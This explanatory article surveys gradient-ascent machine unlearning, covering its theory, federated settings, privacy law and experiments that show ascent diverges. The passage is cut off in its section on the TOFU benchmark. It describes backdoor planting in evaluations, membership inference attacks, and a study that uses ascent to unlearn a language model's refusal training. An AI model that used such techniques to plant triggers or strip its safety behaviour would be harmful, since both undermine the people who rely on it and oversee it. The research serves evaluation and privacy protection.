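# Gradient-ascent unlearning with a distance bound, and why ascent without one can end in an arbitrary model

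## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the removal of some training data's influence from a trained machine-learning model. Deleting the files is not enough, because the changes that training on them made to the model remain. Gradient-ascent unlearning attempts the removal by running the training procedure in reverse on the unwanted data, which takes less computation than many other methods. Without a limit, this can ruin the model, so Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, proposed keeping the model within a fixed distance of a trusted one during the process.

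### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The image classifier in Halimi and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 weights, which is small by current standards. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, it returns ten probabilities, one per digit, and the digit with the highest probability is its answer.

To improve the weights, training needs a number for how bad the current answers are. That number is the loss. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

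loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11. At 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.001 it is 6.91. Complete confidence in the right answer brings the loss down to zero. There is no matching worst score, since the loss keeps growing as p approaches zero.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The algorithm computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, and goes on to the next batch:

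w ← w − η ∇F(w)

Here w is all the model's weights, F is the average loss on the batch, ∇F is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small constant that scales the step. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives gradient ascent, which raises the loss.

### The retrained model as the standard

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest. *Federated Unlearning*, a survey by Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), defines success by comparison with a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning method should be more efficient than retraining and produce a model that an attacker could not, or could barely, distinguish from the retrained one.

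A model can correctly classify records it never trained on, so getting removed data wrong doesn't show that a model has forgotten it. In *Federated Unlearning*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) split a dataset of shoppers' purchase histories among twenty participants and retrained a model without one participant's records. The new model classified 95.2% of the removed records correctly, about the same as its score on other records outside its training data (94.9%), because it had learned general shopping patterns from the other participants' data.

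The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so two training runs on identical data end with different weights, and no single set of weights is *the* retrained model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning in terms of distributions. Training on a point and then unlearning it must yield the same distribution of models as never training on it.

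A method that meets this definition is called exact. Retraining meets it trivially. Bourtoule and colleagues built a faster exact scheme called SISA, which splits the data into separate shards, trains one model per shard and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. To delete a point, a developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on purchase records but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large image collection. A developer also has to adopt it before training begins.

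Approximate methods, including gradient ascent, aim only for a model that is close to a retrained one. Halimi and colleagues point out that the methods that come with a proof of closeness typically work only for convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a deep neural network is not convex, so anyone who applies an approximate method to such a network has to show by measurement that it worked.

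Nobody has an efficient way to calculate what the forget set contributed to the trained weights and subtract it. Each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so one example in an early batch changes every step after it.

That leaves retraining, which takes about as long as the original training. Liu and colleagues measured 1,160 seconds to train a digit classifier and 1,080 seconds to retrain it without one participant. Retraining is impractical for a model that took months to train, especially if deletion requests keep arriving.

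### Who wants data removed

Much of the demand for removing data from trained models comes from privacy law. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people, with some exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, ranks this right among the most frequently exercised data rights.

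Whether the right to erasure requires retraining a model is disputed. The French regulator, CNIL, in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), holds that the right covers the model itself unless the model is anonymous. CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy but accepts that its expense can justify a refusal. For example, the developer of a large language model may in principle refuse a public figure's erasure request, but an insurer whose model reveals the settlement of a customer's claim must in principle offer some solution. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, contrast this position with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who think a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method has a proven guarantee.

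CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse. A method that worked and took little compute would therefore change what the law requires in practice. It could also spare developers an order to erase the whole training dataset or the model, which would be worse for them than retraining. According to the EDPB (2024), a regulator that finds unlawful processing can order such erasure where lesser measures are not possible and erasure is proportionate, and in deciding may consider remedies such as retraining.

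People also want data removed for reasons other than privacy. An organisation that leaves a joint project may want its contribution taken out of the model. Developers also discover after training that some of the data was mislabelled, out of date, or poisoned by an attacker. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that a weaker standard is enough for poisoned data, since the developer only needs to repair the damage to the model's accuracy. Someone who relies on a privacy right, by contrast, has reason to care about any trace of the data that remains.

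### Federated learning and the departing client

The 2022 method is for federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Halimi and colleagues consider a smaller, more stable group, such as a few hospitals or banks, in which every participant ("client") takes part in every round of training.

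Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans train a classifier together. A round of federated averaging, the standard algorithm, goes like this. A central server sends the current model to all three. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own scans, by ordinary gradient descent, and sends back the resulting weights. The server then averages the three sets of weights in proportion to the amount of data behind them:

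w_new = 0.1 · w₁ + 0.3 · w₂ + 0.6 · w₃

If the hospitals return values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 for one weight, its new value is 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.41. The scans stay in their hospitals throughout, and the next round starts from the averaged model.

Now the second hospital withdraws and wants its influence removed from the shared model. It is the target client, and its entire dataset is the forget set. The server holds none of the data, so it can't retrain the model by itself, as a developer in central training usually can if it is willing to spend the compute. The other hospitals would have to start again from random weights because one hospital left, and Romandini and colleagues note that clients from the original training may no longer be available.

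Subtracting the target client's own updates does not remove all of its influence. After the first round, every hospital trains from an average that already contains the target client's contribution, so the other hospitals' later updates also carry traces of it. Liu and colleagues see this as the main reason unlearning methods for central training fail in federated learning. Waiting for the influence to fade does not solve the problem either. In experiments by Romandini and colleagues, global models performed markedly better on the data of clients they had trained with, and this advantage shrank very slowly after a client stopped taking part.

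In FedEraser, a method by Liu and colleagues, the server stores the clients' updates during training. When a client leaves, the server replays the remaining clients' stored updates, correcting the direction of each with brief new local training. This is expected to be four times as fast as retraining. The stored updates may leak information about the clients' data, and Halimi and colleagues set out to avoid storing them.

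### Distance between models

What they use instead requires a number for how far apart two models are. L2 distance is the straight-line distance of school geometry, extended to as many dimensions as there are weights. Write out each model's weights as one long list, subtract the lists entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

‖v − w‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ)² )

For two toy models with two weights each, (0.4, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.6), the differences are 0.3 and 0.4 and the distance is 0.5.

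Two retraining runs differ in their weights by chance alone, so the distance in weights between an unlearned model and a retrained one is weak evidence of whether the data was removed. Testing what the unlearned model does is more informative.

### Measuring removal

Halimi and colleagues judge an unlearning method on efficacy (how well it removes the data), fidelity (how well the model still performs) and efficiency. Fidelity is fairly easy to measure as the model's accuracy on fresh test data of the same kind as the retain set. They measure efficiency by counting the megabytes of model updates that clients send and comparing the total with that of retraining. Efficacy is harder to measure, because a model retrained without the forget set may still do well on it.

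A backdoor test avoids this problem by planting something in the forget set that the model could not learn from the retain set. The researchers stamp a 3 × 3 pixel pattern on a large share of the target client's images and change the labels of those images to a single wrong answer, which is "9" for handwritten digits. The shared model learns to answer "9" whenever the pattern appears. Backdoor accuracy is the percentage of stamped test images of other digits that the model labels as 9. A model retrained without the forget set has not learned to associate the pattern with any digit, but it will still label a few stamped images as 9 through ordinary error. The unlearned model's backdoor accuracy should therefore match the retrained model's, which need not be zero.

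The backdoor test gives a clear result, but it covers only one strong, artificial association. A method might erase that association and still leave fainter traces of the client's ordinary records.

A membership inference attack tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. It exploits the tendency of models to behave differently on examples they have trained on, often by making more confident predictions. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, first train several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data they control. Because they know which records each shadow model trained on, they can then train a classifier to tell from a model's output whether a record was in its training data. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack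 reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% respectively. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, came close to this performance with a far simpler test, which in essence guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low enough.

To measure removal, an evaluator runs such an attack on the target client's records and counts how many it still classifies as training data. A fall in that count suggests better removal until the count reaches the retrained model's level, but any further fall is ambiguous. If unlearning has pushed the loss on the forget set far above the loss on comparable unseen data, the simple threshold test will indicate perfect removal. Yet no retrained model would have such high losses on those records, and an attacker who searched for unusually high losses could identify them.

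## Whether gradient ascent reverses training

Gradient-ascent unlearning applies the ascent step to the forget set alone:

w ← w + η ∇F_f(w)

Here F_f is the average loss on the forget set. The developer starts from the trained weights and repeats the step until that loss has risen by some amount. This doesn't require the retain set or any record of the original training, and it is fast because forget sets are usually small.

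Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trace gradient-ascent unlearning to Golatkar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020 as NegGrad. At about the same time, Graves and colleagues proposed undoing training more literally, by saving gradients during training and later using them to simulate training without the forget set. Jang and colleagues (2022) applied plain ascent to language models. It is now the most common baseline for unlearning in language models, although researchers often report that it makes the models less useful, as Yu, He and colleagues note in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025). Variants such as NegGrad+ add ordinary descent on the retain set to restore usefulness.

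Gradient ascent does not retrace the updates made during training, and it does not return the model to its state before them. It is still usually justified as a way to undo descent. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026), for example, describes it as "effectively reversing the original gradient descent updates". This sounds plausible because ascent flips the sign of the descent step.

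### Why the steps do not cancel

Training for T steps from random starting weights w₀ gives

w_T = w₀ − η [∇F₀(w₀) + ∇F₁(w₁) + … + ∇F_{T−1}(w_{T−1})]

where F_t is the loss on the batch at step t. Each gradient depends on the weights the model had at that moment. To take back a step exactly, a developer would have to add the same gradient, computed at the same earlier weights. Ascent adds gradients computed at w_T and at the new weights that follow.

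Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the raw score of an example's correct answer (the score before the network converts scores into probabilities) has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Early in training, with p at 0.1, the gradient's size is 0.9. Once p reaches 0.999, it is 0.001. The first ascent step on a well-learned example may therefore be hundreds of times smaller than the steps by which the model learned it.

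Using saved gradients avoids this mismatch, but subtracting them still leaves the forget set's effect on every later step. Perfectly reversing all T steps would return the model to w₀, a random network that has also lost what it learned from the retain set. The retrained model generally isn't on the path that training took, so a developer can't reach it by retracing that path.

### Ten points and no place to stop

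Suppose a model has a single weight w, trained to fit ten data points, nine at 0 and one at 10. The loss on a point x is ½(w − x)², so the total loss is lowest at the mean, w = 1. Retraining without the point at 10 gives w = 0.

Ascent on the point at 10 uses the gradient w − 10. With a step of 0.1, it produces these values:

| Ascent steps | Weight | Loss on the removed point | Average loss on the other nine |
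|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 49.0 | 0.005 |
| 2 | −0.89 | 59.3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −1.979 | 71.7 | 1.96 |
| 4 | −3.177 | 86.8 | 5.05 |

The weight passes the right answer, 0, between the first and second steps. Its distance from 10 grows by 10% with each step, so after fifty steps the weight is near −1,046. Ascent doesn't stop at 0 because the update uses only the removed point, whose loss can always increase.

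The example also shows that an ascent step need not undo a descent step. With a step size of 0.1, one descent step on the point at 10 would move a weight from 0 to 1. One ascent step from 1 would move it back only to 0.1, because the gradient is −9 at 1 and −10 at 0.

The retrained model has a loss of exactly 50 on the removed point. The original loss was 40.5, so raising the loss is correct, but 50 is not a maximum. In a real problem, the developer can learn the corresponding loss only by retraining, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Georgiev, Park and colleagues call this the missing targets problem.

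Ascent does start in the right direction here, for a reason that applies more widely. At the minimum of the total loss the gradients of all the points add up to zero: the nine points at 0 contribute +1 each and the point at 10 contributes −9. A step up on the removed point is therefore also a step down on the rest. *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives the general rule for a small step. The loss on any other dataset changes by approximately

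η (g_F · g_D)

where g_F is the gradient on the forget set, g_D is the gradient on the other dataset, and the dot stands for their inner product. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, ascent helps the other data, and if they point the same way, it does harm. Fresh test data that resembles the forget set is likely to be in the second position.

A developer who still had the nine other points could track the loss on them and stop when it began to rise. The server in federated learning doesn't have this data. In a large network that already fits its retain set almost perfectly, the loss on that set may not fall at first.

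### Random forget sets

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) makes the most thorough case against gradient ascent. It attributes the method's failure to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set, and starts with a randomly chosen forget set, where that dependence is clearest.

To the retrained model, which has never seen them, randomly removed examples are just more test data. Its accuracy on them should be close to its test accuracy, and a standard inequality for averages limits how far apart the two can be:

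P(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of removed examples. With 500 of them, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more is at most 0.00009. For a gap of five points the limit is 0.16. With only ten examples and a ten-point gap the formula gives 1.64, which is no limit at all on a probability.

Suppose retraining would give a test accuracy of 90%, and ascent has pushed accuracy on 500 randomly chosen pictures down to 60%. The result is almost certainly not what retraining would have produced. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that unlearning random sets in this way is impossible without degrading the model. The inequality proves less than that. It sets a target only for average accuracy on the forget set, which a developer could meet by stopping the ascent at test accuracy. The retrained model would get some of the 500 pictures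 right with confidence and others wrong, and a developer cannot tell which from the average.

### The tests on CIFAR-10

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested whether careful stopping works in practice. They used a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They tried nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three were random, and the other six were chosen for their images' influence on the model's predictions.

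Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried plain ascent with 35 combinations of learning rate and duration, and ascent followed by descent on the retain set with 48 combinations of settings. For each combination, they produced 100 unlearned models and compared them with 100 retrained ones using KLoM, a measure from Georgiev and colleagues. For a single image, KLoM measures how far the distribution of margins in the unlearned models is from the distribution in the retrained models. The margin is roughly the lead of the correct answer over the alternatives. A KLoM of zero means the distributions match. They report the 95th percentile over the images in a set, so a method can't score well by getting most images right and a few badly wrong.

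Most runs either barely moved from the original model or broke it. On a set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. Some plain-ascent runs on random images improved the score on the forget set but significantly damaged performance elsewhere. On one of the influential sets, some runs that included descent improved the forget score without breaking the model. Removing 0.2% of the data this way took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

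A few plain-ascent runs seemed to succeed when there were only ten random images to remove. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because the right learning rate and stopping time could be identified only by comparing the results with retrained models. A developer without retrained models can't make that choice. Different images also reach their correct level at different times, so any stopping time would be too early for some and too late for others.

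The choice of dataset matters in such tests. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains so many near-duplicates that the original and retrained models hardly differ on the forget set, even when that set makes up 10% of the training data. A method that does almost nothing will therefore appear to work. A backdoor test avoids this problem.

### When ascent starts in the wrong direction

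Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also describe a setting in which gradient ascent fails even with better stopping, which might have fixed the problems described so far. They analyse a simplified form of logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per input. Each record lies along a single axis, and a larger weight on that axis always raises the predicted probability of the correct answer. The loss on a record is e^(−w), where w is the weight on its axis, and a penalty of ½λw² keeps the weights from growing without limit.

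They compare the original model, the retrained model, and the solution of ascent–descent, which lowers the average loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. In all three, each weight has an exact formula, w = W(s/λ), where W(z) is the number that satisfies W·e^W = z. The three differ only in s, which for the original and retrained models is the share of the training records that lie on that weight's axis. For ascent–descent, s is the axis's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

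Take 100 records on two axes, with λ = 0.1. The retain set has 40 records on axis A and 50 on axis B, and the forget set has 2 on A and 8 on B. The formulas give:

| | Original | Retrained | Ascent–descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 1.23 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| Weight on B | 1.41 | 1.39 | falls without limit |

Deletion raises axis A's share of the data from 42% to 44%, so retraining slightly raises the weight on A. Ascent on the two removed records lowers it. The retrained and ascent–descent values therefore lie on opposite sides of the original, and every step towards the ascent–descent value makes the weight on A worse. Stopping early limits the harm, but leaving the weight at its original value would be better.

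This holds when the ratio of removed to retained records on an axis is between about 0.01 and 0.11 for these totals. Axis A's ratio of 0.05 is within that range, but axis B's ratio of 0.16 is above it. On axis B, ascent starts in the right direction, passes 1.39 and never stops. A forget set can't be under-represented on every axis at once, so the result about wrong directions applies to some of a model's weights but not all of them at once. This is narrower than "doing nothing is better" might suggest, but it still means that no single stopping point suits both axes.

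The remaining hope is to repair the damage afterwards by training on the retain set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct an example with four positions on a line in which this fails. The model has two adjustable numbers and must separate positive from negative points:

| Position | Label | Points in the original data | Points after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 4 |
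| 3 | negative | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 |

No setting of the model classifies all four positions correctly. The original model classifies 13 of 14 points correctly, misclassifying only the lone negative point at 3. Retraining after the deletion produces the same boundary, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly.

In ascent–descent, the two removed points at 4 exactly cancel the two identical points that remain there, so position 4 has no effect on the objective. The best boundary now classifies all ten points at −1, 1 and 3 correctly but misclassifies the two retained points at 4. Ordinary training on the retain set from this boundary converges to a nearby local minimum and does not return to the better boundary.

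A developer could avoid this failure by giving the forget set a smaller step than the retain set. However, for any ratio of step sizes, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues can construct another dataset on which ascent fails in the same way. This is a fair objection to a claim that ascent is generally safe. It doesn't show how often real data resembles these datasets, and they acknowledge that their proofs cover only simple models. The four-point example also relies on the removed points being exact copies of retained ones.

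### A case in which one step is enough

At the other extreme, where the examples in the data hardly overlap, Melamed and colleagues prove that ascent works. Their result covers linear classifiers and two-layer networks. In these networks, the first layer consists of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the second layer adds up their outputs with fixed weights.

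The proof rests on an earlier discovery about where training ends up. If gradient descent runs for long enough on such a model, the weights approach a solution of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a margin of at least 1. More precisely, they approach a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for such a solution, known as the KKT conditions. For a linear classifier these conditions imply that the weights are a sum with one term per training example:

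w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_m y_m x_m

Each x is an example's input, each y is its label (+1 or −1), and each λ is a non-negative number that reflects how much that example counts. In a linear classifier, the direction of an example's gradient never changes, so an ascent step on one example moves the weights along that example's x, whatever the current weights are. The gradient at the final weights is therefore good enough, and a step of the right size subtracts exactly that example's term and leaves the sum over the others.

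Removing an example's term also shifts the margin of each remaining example, in proportion to the inner product of the two examples' inputs. Melamed and colleagues therefore assume that all the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. In the two-layer network, a small change in weights can also switch a unit on or off. They add a correction to handle this, but the resulting guarantee is slightly weaker.

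The theorem's assumption is strict: for a network with 100 hidden units and ten training examples of roughly unit length, it requires inner products between examples of at most 0.0000025. Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03, and photographs of the same kind of object have far larger ones. In a simulation with ten points in 1,000 dimensions, the prescribed step still did better than much larger or smaller ones, so the effect may hold in cases the proof doesn't cover.

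The success criterion is also weaker than equality with a retrained model. For a linear classifier, the margin problem has only one solution, and Melamed and colleagues show that the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as the retrained ones. For a two-layer network, many points can meet the conditions. The theorem guarantees only that the unlearned model is near one of them, and retraining might have reached a different one.

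The theorem concerns a single step of a calculated size. Removing one of n points shifts the mean by exactly as much as one ascent step with η = 1/(n − 1), so in the ten-point example, one step with η = 1/9 takes the weight from 1 to 0. No comparable formula exists for a deep network trained on natural data, and developers who use ascent there choose the step size and the number of steps by trial and error.

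*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the proof with the failures. In its analysis, the outcome depends on how strongly the gradients of the forget and retain sets align. When they align closely, updates that remove the forget set damage performance on the retain set, but when they don't, some updates can remove the forget set without this damage. Examples that a model had to memorise individually, such as noisy ones, are therefore easier to remove. This suggests that ascent is better suited to removing an unusual record than one that resembles thousands of others.

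### The order of the steps

Retraining simply leaves the forget set out, so the order of the examples within it can't affect the result. In ascent it does. Let the forget set contain points at 10 and at 4, and start again from a weight of 1 with a step of 0.1. Ascent on 10 and then on 4 gives −0.29. In the opposite order it gives −0.23. The second step always uses a gradient that the first has changed, and to second order the two results differ by

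η² (H_b g_a − H_a g_b)

where g is each example's gradient and H its matrix of second derivatives.

Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, found that changing the order of the forget-set examples in image and text classifiers led to very different balances between forgetting and keeping, even with the same number of steps. They recommend starting with the examples about which the model is most certain, which preserved more accuracy on the retain set than a random order in their tests. A related workshop paper, *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* (2026), reports that sorting by loss or gradient size also affects the outcome, while random orders give widely scattered results.

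*When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies several unlearning methods that process deletion requests one after another. It shows that sorting the requests by a score gives the best order only if their effects combine in a special way. It also finds that when each update shrinks the differences between models, the influence of early requests fades. In the ten-point example, each descent step shrinks the gap between two models by a tenth, while each ascent step widens it by a tenth, so two models that begin 0.01 apart are about 138 apart after a hundred ascent steps.

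Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. They train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders and then run identical ascent on both. The gap between the models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the models can't both stay close to one retrained model. Nor can they both stay close to separate retrained models, each trained in the matching order. Those two retrained models would be a fixed distance apart, and the gap would eventually exceed that distance too, though only after more steps.

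Yu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of five language models from the Llama and Qwen families on the same four datasets in different orders. One dataset taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, and they placed it first, second, third or last. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn it. In the smallest Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 7.9 when the safety data had come first and by only 0.2 when it had come last. Under plain ascent, all five models showed the least forgetting when the safety data had come last.

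If gradient ascent reversed training, the most recent training should be the easiest to undo. The opposite result likely occurs because a model that has just finished training on the safety data fits it closely, so the gradient is weak during the first ascent steps.

### Features that retraining would have learned

The idea of reversal also assumes that unlearning only takes things away. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, construct a case in which deleting data should make a model learn something new. (A feature, here, is a pattern in the input that the model uses to make its predictions.)

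Their data contains a shortcut, a single number that predicts the label in every example, and a subtler pattern, the product of two signs. The product agrees with the label in the retain set but has the opposite sign in the forget set. The two groups cancel out in the full data, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Once the forget set is removed, the product becomes informative, and a retrained model relies on it so heavily that the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. This happens however small the forget set is, because the construction makes the pattern stronger in the forgotten examples as their number falls.

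In this construction, ascent eventually reaches the model that is right for the retain set, because raising the loss on examples in which the pattern is reversed pushes the model towards it. But Dolgova and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is strong enough or the starting weights are small enough, ascent needs almost as long as retraining to reach the same balance of features. Training on random labels for the forget set, a common alternative to ascent, never reaches that balance.

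Dolgova and colleagues also measured features in a small image model trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, after removing 20 of the classes. The eight methods they tested included NegGrad+ but not plain ascent. The main fault of NegGrad+ was over-suppression, meaning that its model lacked features that the retrained models had. To see whether this mattered, they froze each model's internal features and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy, the original 89.7%, and the NegGrad+ model 84.4%.

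## Why ascent on the usual loss never settles

Ascent on cross-entropy loss takes tiny steps at first on well-learned examples. The steps grow until they reach a steady size, and they stay that size for as long as the developer runs the ascent.

### The gradient on the scores

The softmax function converts a classifier's raw scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

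For a correct answer y, the loss −ln(p_y) is the same as

loss = ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …) − z_y

The logarithm's derivative with respect to z_k is p_k. The term −z_y adds −1 for the correct answer and nothing for the others. The gradient on the scores is therefore

p − e_y

where p is the list of probabilities and e_y, the one-hot label, has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 everywhere else. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

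Descent brings p closer to e_y, so the difference p − e_y shrinks to zero. Under ascent, its entry for the correct answer approaches −1, while its entries for the wrong answers add up to nearly 1. The gradient's length therefore stays above 1, and approaches √2 if a single wrong answer gets nearly all the probability.

The table below follows a model with two possible answers. Each step changes the answers' scores directly. The lead is the correct answer's score minus the other score. It starts at 2, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step changes the lead by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer before that step.

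| Steps taken | Lead under descent | Size of next step | Lead under ascent | Size of next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2.83 | 0.056 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 3.29 | 0.036 | −9.57 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 3.84 | 0.021 | −29.57 | 1.00 |

After forty steps of ascent, the probability of the correct answer is about one in seven trillion, and the next step still moves the lead by a full unit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that ascent can reduce this probability either by lowering the correct answer's score or by raising the scores of the other answers.

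Ascent is fast because its gradient doesn't fade, not because the loss has no upper limit. The lead has no upper limit under descent either, but there it grows more and more slowly. *BLADE* (2026) contrasts ascent with a capped loss, whose gradient becomes exactly zero at the cap.

With cross-entropy, the growth is a fixed amount per step. This is still slower than with the squared loss in the ten-point example, where the distance from the removed point grew by 10% with every step.

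### Linear growth in logistic regression

Developers change a model's scores only indirectly, by changing its weights, so the argument needs another step. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) supplies that step for logistic regression with two possible labels. This model computes a single score, the inner product of its weights and the input, and the score's sign determines the label.

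The proof is short when there is only one example to forget. Each ascent step changes the weights by η(1 − p) times the input, in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. If the input has length 1, the score moves by η(1 − p). Since 1 − p starts above zero, rises during ascent and can't exceed 1, the score moves by at least η(1 − p₀)t and at most ηt after t steps, where p₀ is the starting probability. For a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.9, the score moves by between 10 and 100 in 1,000 steps.

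For n examples, the theorem gives

C₁ηt/√n ≤ ‖X(w_t − w₀)‖₂ ≤ C₂ηt/√n

where the rows of X are the inputs in the forget set, so X(w_t − w₀) lists how far each example's score has moved. C₁ and C₂ depend on limits on the size of the starting weights and on the lengths of the inputs, but not on the number of steps.

The theorem assumes a fixed step size, no more forget examples than weights, and inputs that are linearly independent and nearly perpendicular, meaning that the inner product of any two is below a constant divided by n. This bound ensures that the combined effect of all the other examples on one example's score is at most half the effect of that example's own gradient.

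The theorem measures distance by the scores on the forget set. The L2 distance between the weights also grows linearly in this model, since no step is longer than η times the length of the longest input, and the scores can't move far unless the weights do. If the inputs overlap more, the rate may be different, but ascent on a linear classifier still never settles, because the loss is convex and has no maximum.

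Melamed and colleagues proved under similar conditions that one ascent step of the right size removes an example from a linear classifier. Smaller steps on that example move the weights along the same line, so the model passes close to the right weights and continues past them at almost the same speed. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence may be unavoidable in unlearning and object mainly to its speed. Under their own loss, negative preference optimization, the distance grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

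### Networks with several layers

*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to multilayer perceptrons. In these networks, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. Large language models contain many blocks of this kind.

Their argument begins with the scores. Let m be the amount by which the highest wrong score exceeds the correct one. With C possible answers,

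m ≤ loss ≤ ln(1 + (C − 1)e^m)

With ten answers, a loss of 20 requires m to be between 17.8 and 20. If the loss grows without limit, m must too, and so must the scores.

The last layer computes the scores as z = Wa, where W is its weight matrix and a is the output of the layer before it. The size of z is at most the size of W times the size of a, which leaves two possibilities:

- If a stays within some limit, W must grow without limit.
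- If a does not, the gradient on W grows without limit, at least at some steps. Its size is the length of p − e_y times the length of a, and the length of p − e_y stays well above zero.

The theorem assumes that ascent drives the loss to infinity. It doesn't establish that this always happens with a deep network, or how many steps it would take. Weights can also grow under descent, because the loss can reach zero only if the scores go to infinity. But under descent p − e_y shrinks at the same time, so the growth slows greatly.

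The growth can spread from the last layer to earlier ones through backpropagation, which computes the gradients. It starts with p − e_y at the output and works backwards, multiplying by each layer's weights in turn. If the last layer's weights become ten times larger, the signal that reaches the earlier layers can become up to ten times larger. The updates to those layers then get bigger, which enlarges their weights too.

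Garg and colleagues prove that the gradients of earlier layers grow without limit if the outputs of the layers stay bounded, a fixed share of p − e_y lies along the direction that the last layer's weights stretch most, and the layers in between don't cancel any part of the signal. The last condition is demanding, although they call all three reasonable. ReLU networks generally fail it because many units are switched off for any given input and pass nothing back. The proof also needs the layers in between to pass on at least a fixed fraction of the signal, but the theorem only requires the fraction to be above zero at each step. The account of how growth spreads is therefore plausible but not a general law.

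Their measurements support this. They ran 1,000 steps of ascent on a forget set, combined with descent on a retain set, on Phi-1.5, a small language model. They trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the frozen original weights. The gradient size in the perceptron blocks reached about 100,000, but it stayed between about 10 and 100 with adapters whose values could not exceed a fixed limit. The gradients and weights in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, grew far less.

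### Collapse on the TOFU benchmark

Maini and colleagues released TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning in language models, in 2024. It has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else, so the developer can produce a retrained model by repeating just the fine-tuning without the removed authors.

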